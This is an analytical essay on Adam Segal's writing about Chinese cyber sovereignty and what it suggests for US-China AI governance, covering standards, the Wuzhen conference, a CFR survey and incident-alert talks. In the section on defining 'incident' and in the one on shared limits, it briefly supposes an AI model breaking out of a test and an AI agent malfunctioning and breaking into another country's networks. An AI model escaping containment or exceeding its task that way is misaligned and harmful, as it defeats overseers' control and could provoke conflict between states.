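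Technical standards are the least visible means by which China spreads cyber sovereignty. A standard sets how devices from different makers work together, and a company whose patents go into it collects royalties from everyone who uses it. China barely took part in the talks on third- and fourth-generation mobile networks, but at the 2016 Vienna meeting that defined the 5G specifications, Huawei had twice as many representatives as any other company. By 2019 China had also signed 85 standards agreements with 49 countries and regions, according to Segal's written testimony for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *A 'China Model?'* (2020).

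That total is a weak measure of influence, since signing an agreement on standards does not oblige anyone to buy the products. It is an even weaker measure of political change, because Huawei's royalty from a 5G patent does not depend on whether the phone is in a democracy or a dictatorship.

### Wuzhen

Beijing presents its full case for cyber sovereignty at the World Internet Conference. Segal attended in 2015 and, in CFR's *China's Internet Conference* (2015), wrote that much of Xi's speech seemed meant for Washington, although Xi never named the United States. The American government accepted the norm of sovereignty that Xi invoked, but did not think it gave states so much freedom to control content. Three months after his agreement with Obama, Xi also condemned commercial theft alongside surveillance and attacks on government networks. Washington regards the latter two as ordinary espionage.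 Segal suggested that a sceptic might hear this as a pivot, with Beijing planning to use the new norm mainly to criticise the United States.

Xi also promised to protect foreign companies as long as they obeyed Chinese law, and Segal thought American firms would notice the condition as much as the welcome. Xi said that internet governance should not belong to a few parties, but he didn't name an institution to take over. Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's prime minister, called for a greater role for the ITU.

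Besides Medvedev, Pakistan's president and the prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan attended. Western governments sent people from their Beijing embassies, and most technology companies sent the heads of their China offices. China wanted Wuzhen to become the Davos of the internet, but Segal saw a risk that its reach would stay limited to "China's friends".

The meeting did little to persuade him otherwise. In *Final Thoughts on China's World Internet Conference*, Segal complained of overcrowded panels on which speakers rarely answered one another or took questions. A closed session on cybersecurity was reportedly livelier, but the organisers turned many people away. Konstantinos Komaitis recalls in Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body* that at the first conference, in 2014, someone slid a draft declaration under the delegates' hotel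 doors overnight, and few agreed to sign it. China Media Project's *China's Cyber Diplomacy* (2015) argued that the talk of start-ups and online banking was there only to serve foreign policy.

The World Internet Conference drew more important guests in 2017, when Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google attended for the first time. Cook said that Apple shared China's vision of "developing a digital economy for openness and shared benefits". Segal took this as a signal that Apple would follow Beijing's rules, and the company had removed censorship-evading apps from its Chinese store that year. But Apple had an enormous market to protect, so Cook's visit is poor evidence that anyone had been persuaded of cyber sovereignty.

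In July 2022 the World Internet Conference became what Beijing calls an international organisation, though its members are companies, institutions and individuals rather than states. Five of its six founders were Chinese, including Alibaba, Tencent and the state centre that responds to cyberattacks. The sixth was the GSMA, the global trade association for mobile operators. The minister who runs China's internet regulator chairs the conference, according to China Daily (2023). China Daily's *President welcomes founding of World Internet Conference as international body* (2022) put membership at about 100, and by 2024 it had grown to 190, from around 40 countries, according to the World Internet Conference (2024). When Beijing wanted governments as members, it created a separate organisation for AI, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

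Attendance has not borne out Segal's doubt. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) reported about 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions this November, and a 21 percent rise over 2025 in foreign entries for the conference's technology awards. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, and a UN under-secretary-general spoke at the opening. IBM and AMD were among the companies that received an award for their contribution to the internet, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026).

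These figures come from state media, and the headline number makes the event look more important than it was. Nearly 20 countries sent ministerial-level officials. The other guests included people like the Gambian lecturer and the Sri Lankan entrepreneur whom Tao and Yin (2026) interviewed for the state-run Global Times in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*. Visitors also don't necessarily come to endorse Xi's principle. Díaz used her trip to attack the "tecnooligarcas" (tech oligarchs) who control algorithms and markets and to demand regulation of AI, the Spanish outlet Qué! reported in *La vicepresidenta carga contra los 'tecnooligarcas' y pide regular la IA* (2026). In *Keynote Speech by H.E. Li Qiang* (2026), China's premier also expressed concern about algorithms that trap workers, but Díaz, Spain's labour minister, can share that concern without wanting China's censorship.

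Segal's doubt about the new organisation's influence looks sound. The main new document in 2026 was an initiative on open AI containing 18 proposals. Komaitis wrote in 2022 that the organisation was unlikely to displace existing forums, and that China still depended on ICANN and the engineers' standards bodies to advance its agenda. He thought a UN review due in 2025 might give governments a chance to replace the multistakeholder model. Instead, the General Assembly reaffirmed the model in December 2025 and made the Internet Governance Forum, the model's main annual gathering, permanent.

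### The forecast of 2018

In *When China Rules the Web*, Segal wrote that China had "a good chance" of remaking cyberspace in its image. If it succeeded, the internet would be less global and less open, a major part of it would run Chinese applications on Chinese hardware, and China would gain the economic and intelligence benefits that the United States had enjoyed.

Segal listed several things that could go wrong for China. State-led innovation in AI and chips might fail, and central planning might lead companies to overinvest and stifle their own staff. Chinese firms would meet political resistance as they expanded, and Chinese citizens might demand more privacy from them. The United States might recover its economic dynamism or take digital diplomacy more seriously. But Segal thought none of these problems was likely to defeat China's plans, and he predicted that the future of cyberspace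 would be "much less American and much more Chinese" whatever Washington did. That prediction is much more confident than his list of obstacles justifies.

He was partly right about hardware and applications, as the spread of Chinese 5G equipment and TikTok shows. The resistance he described was also real. Australia was still considering whether to keep Huawei out of its 5G networks when he wrote, and it excluded the company that August. The market has since divided along political lines, and Chinese suppliers are strong but far from universal.

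It is less clear whether Chinese rules travelled with the equipment. Segal cited seven straight years of decline in Freedom House's internet freedom scores as a sign that Beijing's vision was ascendant. But that decline began before Xi took power and before the Belt and Road existed, so Chinese persuasion can't have started it. Segal gave a better explanation in the same essay, where he wrote that each country adopts such controls "in support of its own ends", and that all of them can turn to China for equipment, expertise and political support. On this account, China is a supplier and an ally for governments that had already decided to tighten control. Their internet may become more closed without coming to resemble China's.

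The best evidence that the idea itself has appeal is Hulvey's analysis of which states backed the revised telecoms treaty at the ITU's 2012 Dubai conference, and which sides they took in two of the debates there. China argued from sovereignty and the rights of governments, while the United States argued from free markets and individual freedom. Governments that favour a strong state sided with China, as did much of the G77, the main coalition of developing countries. The majority came from "independent" states in the middle of the ideological range, and the African Group adopted China's position as its own. If Hulvey is right, many of these governments understood the choice well enough and preferred China's position, so Segal was wrong to attribute the vote to a lack of technical expertise.

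Still, governments that favor state control might have voted that way even if China had kept silent. The vote also reflects diplomacy in 2012, so it is weak evidence of how a police force uses a Chinese surveillance system it bought years later.

Komaitis argues that China doesn't need to export its whole model, because the surveillance technology, networks and bits of regulation that countries take from it will become embedded until those countries can no longer reject the rest. Segal made a milder claim, that the presence of Chinese engineers and managers would reinforce an existing tendency, especially under authoritarian governments. Segal's claim is easier to believe. Komaitis's would need evidence that buyers of Chinese systems went on to tighten their laws more than similar countries that bought elsewhere, and neither writer offers that comparison. Some buyers choose Chinese technology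 for practical reasons. Xinhua itself reports that a Ugandan developer chose a model from Alibaba for a farming adviser because it was cheap, easy to adapt and better at Ugandan languages.

Segal also concedes that Western calls for controls on online content can look like cyber sovereignty to third countries. Germany's fines for platforms may be the sort of measure he has in mind. A government that wants to silence its critics has no reason to apply the human rights tests that Pielemeier and Riley rely on, and it can cite Germany instead of China as its precedent.

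## What Segal's views imply for governing AI

At the State Department, Segal helped write the *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, an official American answer to cyber sovereignty. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, presented it in May 2024. The strategy centres on "digital solidarity", a term Pablo Chavez had promoted in a 2022 Lawfare article. The term means that partners work together on shared goals, help one another build capacity and come to one another's aid.

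The strategy is weaker evidence of Segal's own opinions than his essays are. He told the Hoover Institution that he had to deal with 18 other agencies and at some point could no longer remember why they were arguing over a word.

Washington wanted its partners to buy network equipment from "trusted" suppliers, those that no authoritarian government could direct without a court being able to intervene. It also wanted them to let data cross borders, keep their rules on data and technology compatible with American ones, and join in punishing states that broke cyber norms. In return, they would get financing, training and help after an attack. According to CSIS's *A New Future for Digital Solidarity?*, for example, the United States provided $25 million to Costa Rica and over $50 million to Albania in 2023 after damaging cyberattacks.

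In GovCIO Media & Research's *State Cyber Plan for Digital Solidarity Tackles Tech Diplomacy* (2024), Segal described digital solidarity as a counter to the digital sovereignty "that many authoritarian states are promoting". But the European Union also has digital sovereignty policies, as CSIS points out, so the slogan was awkward to promote there. CSIS also complained that the State Department had no plan to get states to follow the norms or to deal with those that ignored them, a weakness the cyber coalition shared.

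The plan already covered AI, and one of its early tests of success was a consensus on global norms for developing AI responsibly. Segal also wanted allies to have strong AI companies. He told the Hoover Institution that it would not be great if the top ten were all American, and that he hoped for robust AI systems from the French, the British and the Australians. He reasoned that the United States is better off when its allies' economies are innovative. This hope is in tension with the strategy's complaint about governments that favour domestic suppliers, because a French rival to OpenAI would probably need public money or government contracts to succeed.

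### The prediction of January 2025

Nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, Segal predicted that the new administration would not keep digital solidarity and would "definitely" not keep the work on AI governance. He expected the campaign against Chinese network equipment to continue, and thought the joint work on ransomware should continue too.

He was largely right about AI governance. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is harder to show that a phrase has fallen out of use, and some of the thinking behind this one has lasted. Jessica Brandt, a CFR colleague of Segal's, notes in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, that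 the administration's AI Action Plan supports working with "likeminded" countries on behalf of "shared values". She wonders whether Washington can get partners to cooperate while criticising how they regulate.

Segal did not predict that the Trump administration would open AI talks with Beijing. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, "spooked officials" into opening them. When asked in January 2025 how likely a breakthrough in US-China relations was under Trump, Segal rated it three out of ten, which his interviewer thought was the highest score any guest had given.

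### Two leading states and a few firms

In his 2026 essay *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes a world in which two states dominate AI. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of the chips that train and run AI), and China had 15 percent. The United States attracts the most talented researchers, but China trains close to half of the top tier.

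These figures make the American lead look larger than it now is. ChinaFile, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, describes the lead in frontier AI as narrow. It also says Chinese firms are arguably ahead in industrial use and in adoption across the Global South, helped by models that anyone can download. This still supports Segal's view that two states matter most.

Segal doubts that anyone else can catch up with the United States and China. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to lead in some part of the technology, such as chips, data centres or energy, and so depend less on Washington and Beijing. Many of them talk about AI sovereignty, which means controlling the chips, data centres, models and data their AI relies on. Segal thinks this may be a "pipe dream", and a more distant one for developing economies. His doubt is conditional. The gap will widen if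 building models continues to take colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI also becomes able to speed up its own development.

This is very different from hoping for robust French and Australian AI. The two positions are compatible if an ally can have a good AI company without controlling everything the company runs on, which is roughly what digital solidarity offered. But the ally has to trust the United States to keep supplying the rest. Segal warns that American firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. A government that takes this warning seriously has a good reason to want some AI sovereignty, even if the resulting AI is second-rate.

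The other half of Segal's argument concerns the companies. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Segal writes that the leading laboratories understand what they are building better than regulators do, so a sudden advance or a hidden weakness could catch governments unprepared. He also thinks the United States has not settled the balance between the firms and the state. His example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while its forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran.

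Segal's remedy is oddly mild for this diagnosis. He wants the government to build strong relations with the firms and regulate in a way that supports innovation, and he warns that overstepping would slow American AI and put off foreign customers. That may be good industrial policy, but it doesn't give a regulator a way to find out what the laboratories know.

Outsiders can see even less of China. In his part of the CFR collection, Segal picked four developments to watch there in 2026.

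- **Innovation and diffusion.** Chinese companies like to publicise a strong language model, but chip makers may overstate or understate their progress. The spread of AI through the economy could matter more than either, and it is harder to measure.
- **Adoption for national security.** The PLA wants AI to speed up communication and decisions. Evidence also emerged in 2025 of Chinese operators using AI agents in cyberattacks.
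- **The position of private companies.** They drive China's AI economy and seem to be selling more to the military, though the older defence firms still supply most of it.
- **Uptake abroad.** Individual firms will make most of these choices, and they will care whether a model works with their payment, identity and security systems.

He concluded that this called for "some humility about what we think we know". He is more confident in *The AI Balance of Power*, where he sees "little question" that the Communist Party is in command of China's technology firms and counts the stability of that relationship as one of China's advantages.

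### What 362 experts expected

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Segal and Brandt report on a survey of CFR's members and partner institutes about AI in 2035. They collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, and 237 of those covered every section. Respondents rated how coherent they expected governance to be, on a scale where 100 stood for common, enforced rules among all the major countries. More than 80 percent expected low coherence, meaning a score below 50, and the median answer was 29.

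Respondents split over how many actors will be able to build frontier AI. About 46 percent expected that ability to stay with two or three actors, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens. Only 10 percent chose a score near the middle, so the split reflects real disagreement rather than uncertainty.

Age partly explains the result. Only 32 percent of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, and this age group made up 41 percent of those who gave their age. Based on the published figures, about 57 percent of the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64 expected concentration. The small majority for diffusion therefore depends on how many older members answered.

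A plurality of the experts surveyed thought a deal between Washington and Beijing was the most likely starting point for binding international rules. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and a similarly large share thought a binding treaty would. Brandt and Segal's shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, reports that 70 percent called an accident "the most likely trigger for change". This is a stronger claim than the full results support, because someone can think an accident would make governance more coherent without thinking it the most likely trigger.

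The survey's sample isn't globally representative. Among the roughly 230 people who answered the optional questions, 84 percent lived in North America, and less than 1 percent lived in each of Africa south of the Sahara, Latin America, the Middle East, and South and Southeast Asia. The doubts about AI in the Global South therefore come almost entirely from people who live elsewhere. More respondents rated themselves familiar or better with international relations (73 percent) than with AI (39 percent). The survey is useful as a record of what people in CFR's circle expect, and CFR claims little more for it.

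### Shared words, different meanings

Segal has not published a set of lessons for AI from his cyber work, so most of the lessons here are inferred from his record. One comes from the GGE, where Washington and Beijing both accepted that international law applied in cyberspace and then disagreed about what that meant. In their AI talks, they could easily agree on a principle and again disagree about its meaning.

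Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, around Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence (SI)", while the Chinese State Council called it AI. The two governments probably don't disagree about scope, because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "Super Intelligence" instead.

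"Incident" is the more troublesome word. If an American laboratory's model broke out of a test and the staff contained it within an hour, Beijing would presumably want to know, but the company would presumably prefer not to tell it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

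The newest understanding has the same problem. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The word "involved" covers an officer who studies each target, but arguably also one who approves a list of several hundred targets that software has drawn up.

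Violations of AI norms may be harder to detect than violations of hacking norms. American investigators found Volt Typhoon's code on American systems, so officials could then argue about which norm it broke. With AI, outsiders cannot easily tell what a laboratory's unreleased model can do, or whether a person rather than an AI made a military decision.

### Limits that serve both sides

Segal argued about nuclear command systems that rivals may keep to a narrow limit if breaking it endangers them both. If the same is true of AI, which is again an inference, the incident channel has a decent chance. An AI agent that malfunctioned and broke into Chinese networks could look to Beijing like an American attack, much as a spy in a nuclear command system can look like a saboteur. Both governments would want a warning before anyone retaliated.

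MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also favour narrow cooperation. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practice on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. American officials left out chip controls when they proposed the alert system, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Omitting chip controls makes agreement easier but doesn't resolve the dispute over them. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the dispute over AI chips unresolved two months later.

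Two governments could cover most of frontier AI by dealing with perhaps a dozen companies, whereas cyber norms have to restrain every state that can hire hackers. But a government can't warn its rival about an accident until the company involved reports it, and the Anthropic quarrel shows that relations between governments and companies can break down.

If the 54 percent in the CFR survey are right, the advantage of small numbers will not last, and a bilateral limit on frontier AI will cover a shrinking share of the people able to build it. Segal raised a version of this problem in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model. He said that such a model can spread very quickly and that it was unclear what controls the United States could keep on it.

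### Friends first, or everyone at once?

Segal found the UN cyber talks more useful among allies than against adversaries. This is only weak evidence that AI norms will also take hold among allies first. Cyber norms covered the activities of America's allies because they had networks to defend and hackers of their own to restrain, but few of them have a frontier AI laboratory. If the United States stays out, its allies' AI rules will mostly apply to products developed elsewhere.

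Such rules can still matter, since AI companies want customers in those countries, and respondents to the CFR survey expected the European Union to be an important driver of global governance. But market rules apply when someone sells a model, and they do much less to limit what a company does with a model inside its own laboratory, where some of the most serious risks may arise.

China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Its AI cooperation organisation has moved beyond a proposal. Segal's remarks on uptake are a reason not to read too much into these agreements, because a government can sign one without controlling which model a bank in its capital buys.

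Two other efforts try to include everyone. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose sessions are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel will assess evidence, not write rules. That is sensible when governments know so little, but its members will depend on what the laboratories choose to disclose. An essay on Longterm Wiki describes Washington as "aggressively dismissing" global governance of AI, and predicts that China will gain influence in international organisations, though the organisations themselves may become less influential.

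The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the other proposal on 30 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it while it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so Burnham cannot start with a group of like-minded countries. He will need Trump to accept something that sounds much like what Trump rejected in Shenzhen. Incident disclosure looks like the most promising part, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed to a small version of it with each other.

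### When to start talking

Segal has come closest to stating the last lesson himself. Asked what he wished the Biden administration had done differently on China, he said it should have started talking to Beijing about cyber issues earlier, and he mentioned the AI discussions as one of the contacts that came late. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyber ambassador, hoped the meeting would start a communications channel. The two governments announced such a channel more than two years later.

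China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from nuclear history that credible talks on controlling AI will not be possible until China has comparable capabilities, as the Soviet Union eventually did. A state that is behind has little reason to accept limits that would keep it there. For now, the piece recommends that the United States settle for simpler principles, such as a pause for defenders to catch up whenever a new model goes well beyond the state of the art.

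This is a good argument about treaties that cap capabilities but a poor one against an incident channel, since a weaker laboratory can have an accident too. If the American lead is as narrow as ChinaFile reports, parity may not be far off. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) add that talks would give Washington some insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That should appeal to Segal, who complains that outsiders know too little about both.

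The cyber norms were vaguely worded even though talks began early, and AI changes faster than diplomats usually work. Much will depend on who attends the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the stalled Geneva meeting as a reason to pair senior officials with technical experts. Segal has a related worry from his cyber work. When he read the Chinese Foreign Ministry's documents, he did not know whether the PLA had contributed to them. A promise about AI in military decisions is worth much less if the PLA had no part in making it.
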